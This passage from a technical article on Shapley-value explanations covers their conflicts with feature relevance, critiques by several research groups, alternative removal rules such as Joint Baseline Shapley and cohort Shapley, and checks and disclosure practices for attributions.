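| 2 | 75% | 50% | −25 |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

In a random order, the first feature is equally likely to come after none, one, two or three of the others. Its Shapley value is therefore the plain average of the last column, −17.2 points. All four values must add up to 100 − 81.25 = 18.75, so the other three features get 12.0 points each. The irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute size. (The paper prints this function with one digit too many, but the version here reproduces its scores.)

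The calculation treats all sixteen inputs as equally likely, which makes the features independent and uniformly distributed. Marginal, conditional, product-of-marginals and uniform removal therefore give the same values, and every hybrid input is realistic. So neither sparse data nor the choice between marginal and conditional removal causes the conflict. Baseline removal could give different values, but Huang and Marques-Silva found even more conflicts when they used it in initial experiments.

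### How often scores and relevance disagree

In one of two comparisons, Huang and Marques-Silva tested the SHAP software against exact Shapley values. They trained decision trees on six public datasets with yes-or-no features and explained all 3,200 possible inputs. The software ranked the features in the same order as the exact values for only 113 inputs (3.5%), and it misordered more than eight pairs of features for about 30% of inputs. These errors come from the software rather than from Shapley values themselves. Some may be harmless, because several features in a small tree often have equal Shapley values, and any noise in the software's estimates then breaks the tie.

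The other comparison tested the exact values against logical relevance. Huang and Marques-Silva extended it to published decision trees and other classifiers in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). The last column gives the share of cases in which some irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than some relevant one:

| Classifiers | Cases | Share in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| All 65,536 functions of four yes-or-no features | 1,048,576 | 10% |
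| Six trees trained on public datasets | 3,200 | 31% (3–59% per dataset) |
| Published tree for diagnosing meningitis | 768 | 20% |
| Published tree for judging whether fruit is ripe | 486 | 17% |
| Five decision diagrams built from public datasets | 866 | 26% (12–33% per dataset) |

The paper emphasises a higher figure for the four-feature functions, 62%, but this is the share of functions with a conflict for at least one of their sixteen inputs. The worked example is also extreme. Every irrelevant feature outscored every relevant one in only about 0.15% of the cases. A relevant feature scored exactly zero in at most 4% of them, and never in the six trained trees.

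All these counts assume uniform inputs. For the meningitis tree, this treats every combination of symptoms, age group and sex as equally common, so the 20% is not a rate for real patients. Huang and Marques-Silva answer that one counterexample is enough to refute a theory. One counterexample does refute the claim that Shapley values always track relevance, but an analyst can't use it to estimate how often the values will be misleading.

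### Regression and continuous models

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, extend the argument to models that predict numbers. Their simplest example has two features:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input being explained is (1, 1), and all four possible inputs are equally likely. When x₁ is 1, the output is always 1, so x₂ is irrelevant. The average output is 0.75 over all inputs and 1.25 over those with x₂ = 1. Revealing x₁ therefore raises the expected output by 0.25 if it is revealed first and lowers it by 0.25 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is 0, while that of x₂ is 0.25. Someone reading these scores would conclude that x₂ matters and x₁ doesn't, although changing x₂ alone can't alter the output.

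Models without jumps can behave in the same way. For continuous outputs, the analyst must first choose a tolerance below which a change doesn't count. Létoffé and colleagues' continuous example can be written as

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 + (x₁ − 1) × g(x₁, x₂)

where g is always positive and both features are spread evenly between 0 and 2. At x₁ = 1 the output is 1 whatever x₂ is, so x₂ affects only how strongly the output reacts to x₁. They choose g so that the average output is 1 − α when nothing is known and 1 + α when only x₂ = 1 is known. For the case (1, 1), the two effects of x₁ again cancel. It gets 0, and x₂ gets α, which can be any positive number.

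Another example is less convincing because its misleading scores come from averaging arbitrary class codes. The four classes are coded 0, 1, 4 and 7, and the value function averages these codes. The model predicts class 1 exactly when the first feature is 1, yet that feature gets a score of 0 and the two irrelevant features get 0.083 and −0.5. If the analyst instead explains the probability of class 1, the first feature gets all the credit and the others get none.

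In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang had suggested that Shapley values mislead because they count some coalitions they should ignore. Létoffé and colleagues therefore propose a different value function, which is 1 if a coalition is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. With this function, the three relevant features in the four-feature example each get a Shapley value of 1/3, and the irrelevant one gets 0.

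Such scores are hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding relevance is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so no measure that respects relevance can be computed quickly in general. Létoffé and colleagues' software, nuSHAP, can avoid this difficulty by checking sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. But this can bring back the sparse-data error, because a feature value that appears in no other sampled row trivially "guarantees" the prediction. If every value is unique, all features get equal shares.

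A comparison of nuSHAP's feature rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets used a measure of overlap that gives most weight to the top features. The average overlap, where 1 means identical rankings, ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for the four-feature iris data. The low figures show that the two tools measure different things, but not which one is more useful.

### Averages and guarantees

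One could reply to these examples that a Shapley value describes averages over possible inputs, while relevance concerns guarantees. In the meningitis data, for example, the tree predicts the disease for one patient even though the patient has no petechiae (small spots on the skin). The absence of petechiae has a Shapley value of −0.14, while the absence of vomiting and the area where the patient lives have values of only 0.045 each.

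In this tree, petechiae alone guarantee the diagnosis, so their absence makes the disease less likely on average, which explains the negative score. But no minimal set of feature values that guarantees the diagnosis includes the absence of petechiae, so it counts as irrelevant. Any feature value that can only count against the prediction is always irrelevant, and its Shapley value is zero or negative. The first feature in the four-feature example has such a value, because changing it to 1 would guarantee an output of 1.

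Huang and Marques-Silva reject this reply. They cite an influential 2010 paper in which Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko promised that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets zero, and they doubt that the scores have any meaning that would not mislead people. The petechiae score does have such a meaning, as evidence against the diagnosis. Their objection is stronger for the regression example, where x₁ gets zero because two effects cancel. A reader cannot tell from the score alone whether this happened or x₁ has no effect.

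Relevance also has limits. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls irrelevance a fairly demanding condition, since an irrelevant feature must be absent from every minimal sufficient set. A feature that matters for one combination in a million can therefore be as relevant as one that matters for half of them. In their basic form, the guarantees must also hold for impossible inputs, such as the 20-year-old client with 25 years of work experience.

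### What an additive summary leaves out

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object to dividing a prediction into one number per feature. Suppose a model multiplies d independent features that each average zero. If any feature is unknown, the average output is zero, so only the full set of features can have a nonzero value. Every feature therefore gets the same Shapley value, f(x)/d.

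When the two features are 0.1 and 30, the output is 3 and each feature gets a Shapley value of 1.5. But raising the first feature by 1 raises the output by 30, while raising the second by 1 raises it by only 0.1. The equal shares here result only from the interaction between the features, unlike the earlier ones, which resulted from a lack of matching rows and from duplicate features.

The equal split is defensible, because replacing either factor with its average of zero makes the product zero. But the explanation doesn't show that the features interact. At (2, 2), the models x₁ + x₂ and x₁x₂ both output 4, and each feature gets a Shapley value of 2 in both. If x₁ then drops to 0, the sum falls to 2 and the product to 0.

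Kumar and colleagues trace the problem to the linearity axiom, which they call additivity. Adding two models together makes sense when the models are additive, but Kumar and colleagues see little reason to require additivity otherwise. Without this axiom, the Shapley value is no longer the only formula that satisfies the remaining axioms.

### Questions that people ask

Kumar and colleagues also draw on social science research finding that people usually want to know why one thing happened and not another. A Shapley explanation compares the prediction with the average output, but there may be no case with that output. In the loan example, no applicant has the average score of 614. Comparing the applicant with one real person would avoid this problem, but the analyst would have to choose that person.

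People are also selective about causes. In an example that Kumar and colleagues take from this research, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. People tend to name the temperature as the cause, even if they know which mutation the beetle has, because the temperature is necessary and neither mutation is. With a normal beetle as the baseline, the Shapley value splits the credit equally between the temperature and the mutation if the beetle has only one mutation. If it has both, the temperature gets two-thirds, which is closer to what people say.

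Others want to know how to get a better result. Kumar and colleagues consider a score of 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard bell curve. The average score is 0, and a person with x = 1 gets 2, so x has a Shapley value of +2. This person might try to raise x, but their score is already at its maximum and would fall to 1 at x = 2. The Shapley value can also be far from the amount the score would drop if a feature changed. The loan applicant's steady job has a marginal value of 53 points, but losing it would lower the score by 150.

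Developers mostly use Shapley explanations to judge whether a model is acceptable. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP showed, yet relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. They also cite a 2019 experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

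## Removal rules that try to avoid both errors, and checks to run

Some removal rules are designed to limit the errors that come from filling in removed features, but no rule can stop people from misreading an exact Shapley value. Each of these designs also involves a trade-off, so an analyst still needs to check the result.

### Multiplying the output by the density

Yeh and colleagues proposed Joint Baseline Shapley, which uses the same hybrid inputs as baseline removal. It multiplies the model's output for each one by the input's density p, a measure of how common such inputs are in the data:

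v(S) = f(x_S, b_R) × p(x_S, b_R)

If a hybrid input never occurs, its density is zero, so the model's output for it doesn't affect the attributions. In the earlier example, the model is x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂) and the two features are always equal. With (−1, −1) as the reference input, the attributions for (1, 1) are 0.5 and 0.5 for every c, while marginal removal gave 1 + c and −c.

Yeh and colleagues derive the rule from seven axioms about the value function:

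- Linearity: mixing two models, or two data distributions, mixes their value functions in the same proportions.
- Symmetry: two features that play the same role in the model, the density, the explained case and the reference add the same amount to any coalition.
- Dummy: a feature that affects neither the output nor the density adds nothing.
- Null: with no features known, v depends only on the output and density at the reference.
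- Efficiency: v(all features) − v(no features) is the difference in output times density between the explained case and the reference.
- Set relevance: v(S) depends only on inputs that have the known values.
- Robustness: if a change to the model, multiplied by the density, is small for every input, v changes only slightly.

Yeh and colleagues prove that output times density is the only value function that satisfies all seven axioms. Roughly, linearity, set relevance and robustness restrict the value function to weighted sums of output times density over inputs that share the known values. The dummy and null axioms then rule out every such input except the one whose removed features equal the reference. They add that the proof does not need efficiency, but without it the value function is unique only up to a constant factor, since doubling v everywhere violates no other axiom.

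Baseline removal fails the robustness axiom because it ignores density. Conditional removal also fails because, when the known values are rare, it averages over only a sparse region of the data, and changing the model there can change the average a lot.

To estimate the density, Yeh and colleagues train a classifier to tell real rows from hybrid inputs, as in Zhao and colleagues' drift test. Rearranging the earlier formula for such a classifier's score, D, gives

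p = u × D / (1 − D)

where u is now how common the input is among these hybrids. They treat u as constant, so a score of 0.9 means a density nine times as high as a score of 0.5. High scores are delicate, because a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the estimate. The assumption about u can also fail. In the loan case, with "neither" as the reference and every mask equally likely, 52% of the hybrids would have neither a job nor a home and only 12% would have both. Treating these shares as equal would make "neither" look less than a quarter as common, relative to "both", as it really is.

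### The ImageNet test

Yeh and colleagues tested the rule on photographs from 50 classes of ImageNet. They deleted pixels from 50 images, starting with those with the highest Shapley values, and measured the area under the curve as the result fell. A smaller area is better because it means the top-ranked pixels mattered more.

| Quantity measured | Joint Baseline Shapley | Baseline removal | Conditional removal (surrogate) |
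|---|---|---|---|
| Output times density | 0.207 | 0.270 | 0.348 |
| Output alone | 0.549 | 0.504 | 0.556 |

The first measure, output times density, favours Joint Baseline Shapley by design because the method divides that same quantity among the pixels. Baseline removal did best on the output alone, but that measure may not be neutral either, because deleting pixels resembles baseline removal. Joint Baseline Shapley had a clearer advantage over the surrogate in training time, as its density classifier took 74 seconds to train, compared with 2,976 for the surrogate.

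A more basic objection is that the attributions no longer add up to the change in the prediction. In the loan case, with "neither" as the reference, the calculation goes like this:

| Known features | Output | Density | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0.28 | 140 |
| Job | 600 | 0.12 | 72 |
| Home | 550 | 0.12 | 66 |
| Both | 700 | 0.48 | 336 |

The job gets an attribution of 101 and the home gets 95. Their sum happens to be close to the 200-point difference in score, but the sum measures a difference in score multiplied by probability. If the bank added 100 points to every score, the attributions would rise to 111 and 105, even though the differences between applicants would stay the same. If the bank gave everyone a score of 600, the job and the home would still get 60 each, because having both is more common than having neither.

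Rare cases are a particular problem for Joint Baseline Shapley. In Yeh and colleagues' simulation with the case (3, −3, 10), the model ignores the third feature. They report that the method gives this feature low importance even with ten rows, but they count any attribution at or below zero as correct. The case is so rare that its output times density is almost zero, and this product is also zero at the reference because the output there is zero. The attributions must therefore add up to about zero. Since the first two features get equal attributions, the irrelevant third feature gets about −2 times the attribution of either one.

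*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes ManifoldShap, which keeps the model's output in its original units and averages only over the hybrid inputs that count as realistic. In simulations with known functions, its values hardly changed when the function changed in low-density regions, but they were less accurate measures of each input's causal effect than those from marginal removal. ManifoldShap does not correct the error from wrong weights. In the loan case, every combination is realistic, so it would give the same 53 and 33 points as marginal removal.

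### Averaging over observed rows only

*Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2019) introduces cohort Shapley, which uses no hybrid inputs. For each feature, the analyst decides which values count as similar to the explained case's. For a categorical feature this may mean the same category, and for a numeric one any value within a set distance. The value of a coalition is the average prediction over all rows that are similar to the explained case on every feature in the coalition. If "similar" means "identical", this is exact matching.

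Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, give an example with three yes-or-no features in which the combination (1, 1, 0) is impossible. One of their models outputs 1 for that combination and 0 for all others, so every cohort averages 0 and no feature gets any credit. For the case (0, 0, 0), marginal removal would give the third feature 1/21 and the other two −1/42 each, solely because of the model's output for the impossible combination.

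In their 2019 paper, Mase and colleagues also explained a model of house prices in 506 areas around Boston. None of these areas combines a high crime rate with a large share of big building lots. For one area with a predicted price of $28,380, baseline removal ranked crime as the most important feature, while cohort Shapley ranked it among the least important. One hybrid input in the baseline calculation combined big lots with the average crime rate, and the model predicted a price of only $14,170 for it.

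Mase and colleagues attribute crime's high rank to this unreliable prediction. But their definition of similarity probably contributed to crime's low rank under cohort Shapley. They counted two values as similar if they were within a tenth of the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and they note that few areas fell outside this window for crime. If nearly every row counts as similar on a feature, revealing that feature can hardly change the average.

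Cohort Shapley therefore removes the error from unrealistic inputs but keeps the tradeoff of near matching, in which narrow windows leave few rows and wide ones add structural bias. With wide windows, the attributions may not add up to the case's prediction minus the average, because the final cohort can contain other rows. Like conditional removal, the method can also credit features that the model doesn't use. But it needs only a table of predictions, so Mase and colleagues could apply it to COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending, without access to the model.

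### Borrowing values from the nearest rows

Nearest-neighbour replacement finds the k rows closest to the explained case on the known features and copies the removed features' values from them. The analyst then runs the model on the completed inputs and averages the outputs. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this method to estimate conditional values for a neural network trained on census data.

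Unlike a fixed window, this method always finds k rows. In the earlier example with a noise value of 5, exact matching gave the noise 5 points of false credit. With the ten nearest other rows, the false credit would average 0, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points.

But the nearest rows may be far away. Suppose the analyst has 100 rows and two bell-shaped features with a correlation of 0.8, and the known feature is 3 standard deviations above its average. The ten nearest rows average only about 1.7 on that feature, so the replacement values average about 1.4 when they should average 2.4. The method reduces false credit from unique values and creates fewer unrealistic inputs than marginal removal, but at the edge of the data its estimates move toward the marginal ones. More rows reduce this error, and a larger k increases it.

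### Treating correlated features as one player

An analyst can also group related features and reveal or remove them together. If age and years of work experience form one group, no hybrid input can describe a 20-year-old with 25 years of experience. In the model x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂), the two features get a combined attribution of 1 under marginal removal for every c. Grouping also reduces computation, since ten features in four groups have 16 coalitions instead of 1,024.

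Adding up features' separate Shapley values afterwards differs from treating the group as a single player. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting such totals for correlated features, and Aas and colleagues did so for the mortgage data. Before the values are added, however, the software has already run the model on inputs that split the group, and the total can differ from what the group would get as a single player. For example, if three features have an effect only when all three are known, each gets a third of the credit, so two of them add up to two-thirds. As a single player, those two would get half.

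Grouping prevents unrealistic combinations within a group but not between groups, and it doesn't show how much each feature in a group contributes. It also doesn't solve the shortage of matching rows, because a row must match on every feature in a group once the group is known. Choosing the groups by correlation can miss impossible combinations, because two features that are never both high, like crime and big lots in Boston, may be only weakly correlated.

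### Checks for unrealistic inputs

Comparing removal rules shows how much the choice of rule matters for a given case. If marginal and conditional removal give nearly the same attributions, dependence between the features probably has little effect on the explanation. If they differ, the cause may be the dependence or a poor conditional estimate, and a score such as MSE_v, computed on held-out cases, can help to tell which.

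Sarpong and Commey suggest an order for investigating such disagreements. The analyst first confirms that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compares the removal rules and references, and then measures each method's approximation error against a longer run. They treat a disagreement as substantive only if it remains after these steps.

For baseline removal, trying a second reference also helps. Chen and colleagues show that using averages instead of zeros as the reference makes a linear model's attributions independent of how gender is coded.

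To measure drift, an analyst can flag out-of-distribution inputs with a classifier like Zhao and colleagues'. If a large share of inputs are flagged, the model's behaviour outside the data could affect the explanation. To check whether it does, the analyst can drop the flagged inputs and recalculate the explanation. The explanation may be unreliable if it changes a lot or if a coalition has no realistic inputs left.

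### Checks for too few rows

Repeating an explanation with different background rows shows how much it depends on the sample. The error halves when the number of rows quadruples, so one run with four times as many rows also gives a rough idea of the remaining error. Keeping the sampled coalitions the same across runs isolates the effect of the background rows.

Rerunning a conditional estimator on the same training rows repeats the same error, so a stricter test is to resample the rows and refit it. For cohort Shapley, Mase and colleagues use the Bayesian bootstrap, which recalculates the values many times with random weights on the rows to produce confidence intervals. But if no other row is similar to the case on some feature, the cohort matched on that feature contains only that case under any weights, so the false credit does not show up in the interval.

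To check a conditional estimator for false credit, the analyst can add a column of random numbers that the explained model ignores, fit the estimator with this column included, and explain some cases. Any credit the column gets is false. The column should include some rare, extreme values, because the surrogate in Zhao and colleagues' test gave noise high importance at such values. If real features get no more credit than the noise column, their credit may be false too. This check can't detect errors in marginal or baseline removal, which always give an unused column zero credit.

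The last check for sparse data is to flag cases with few similar rows. For each coalition, the analyst counts the rows close to the explained case on the known features. If only four rows are close and their scores have a standard deviation of 50 points, their average has a typical error of 25 points, about two-thirds of the 38 points attributed to the home in the loan case.

A single measure of distance from the centre of the data can miss a case that is unusual in only one feature. Among 100 independent, normally distributed features, one value 5 standard deviations from its average raises the expected squared distance from 100 to 124, but the squared distance of ordinary cases already has a standard deviation of about 14. The analyst should therefore also check each feature separately.

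### Refitting the model

Retraining shows whether a ranking reflects more than the accidents of one training run. Caraker and colleagues suggest training five models with different random seeds and calculating, for each pair of correlated features,

Z = |average difference in importance| / (standard deviation of the difference / √M)

where M is the number of models. If income's importance minus that of savings is 2, 5, −1, 4 and 0 in the five models, Z is about 1.75. Caraker and colleagues consider a pair unresolved below 1.96, and advise averaging the importance over at least 25 models.

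A higher Z does not make a single model's ranking reliable. Caraker and colleagues say that pairs above the threshold change order in at most 2.5% of models, apart from a correction for small M. But by their formula, a pair exactly at the threshold with five models would change order in about 19% of them. With five models, the usual statistical cutoff would also be about 2.8 instead of 1.96.

They also offer a screen for tree models that takes less computation. It compares how often a single model splits on each feature. On the breast cancer data, 46 of the 49 feature pairs it flagged were unstable, but it found only 27% of all unstable pairs. Their workflow treats a model with no flagged pairs as reliable, which is hard to justify when the screen misses so many unstable pairs.

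### What to disclose

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, which they present as a proposal and not as an agreed standard. They fill it in for a credit-risk model, condensed here:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and output explained | Boosted trees, probability of default |
| Features and any grouping | 14 columns |
| Reference or background data | 1,000 rows from the training data |
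| Removal rule and calculation | Marginal, exact TreeSHAP |
| Axioms satisfied | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy and others |
| Approximation error and random seeds | Exact calculation, no sampling error |
| Whether attributions change when the model's weights are random | Yes, similarity below 0.1 |
| A measure of faithfulness or stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| Known failure modes | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

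The entry for sampling error is too optimistic. TreeSHAP is exact for the 1,000 background rows, but a different 1,000 would give different values.

If the analyst has restricted the order in which features can be revealed, the report should also state that restriction. Lee and colleagues compared two sets of assumptions about which census features come before others, using the same value function for both, and the attributions changed noticeably.

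For correlated features, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the group's total importance and the estimated share of retrained models that reverse the order within the group, and telling readers to treat the features as interchangeable. In their example of a rejected loan applicant, the notice would name income and debt-to-income ratio as joint reasons. Neither set of recommendations explicitly includes reporting how many rows resemble the explained case, though a reader needs that number to judge a conditional explanation.
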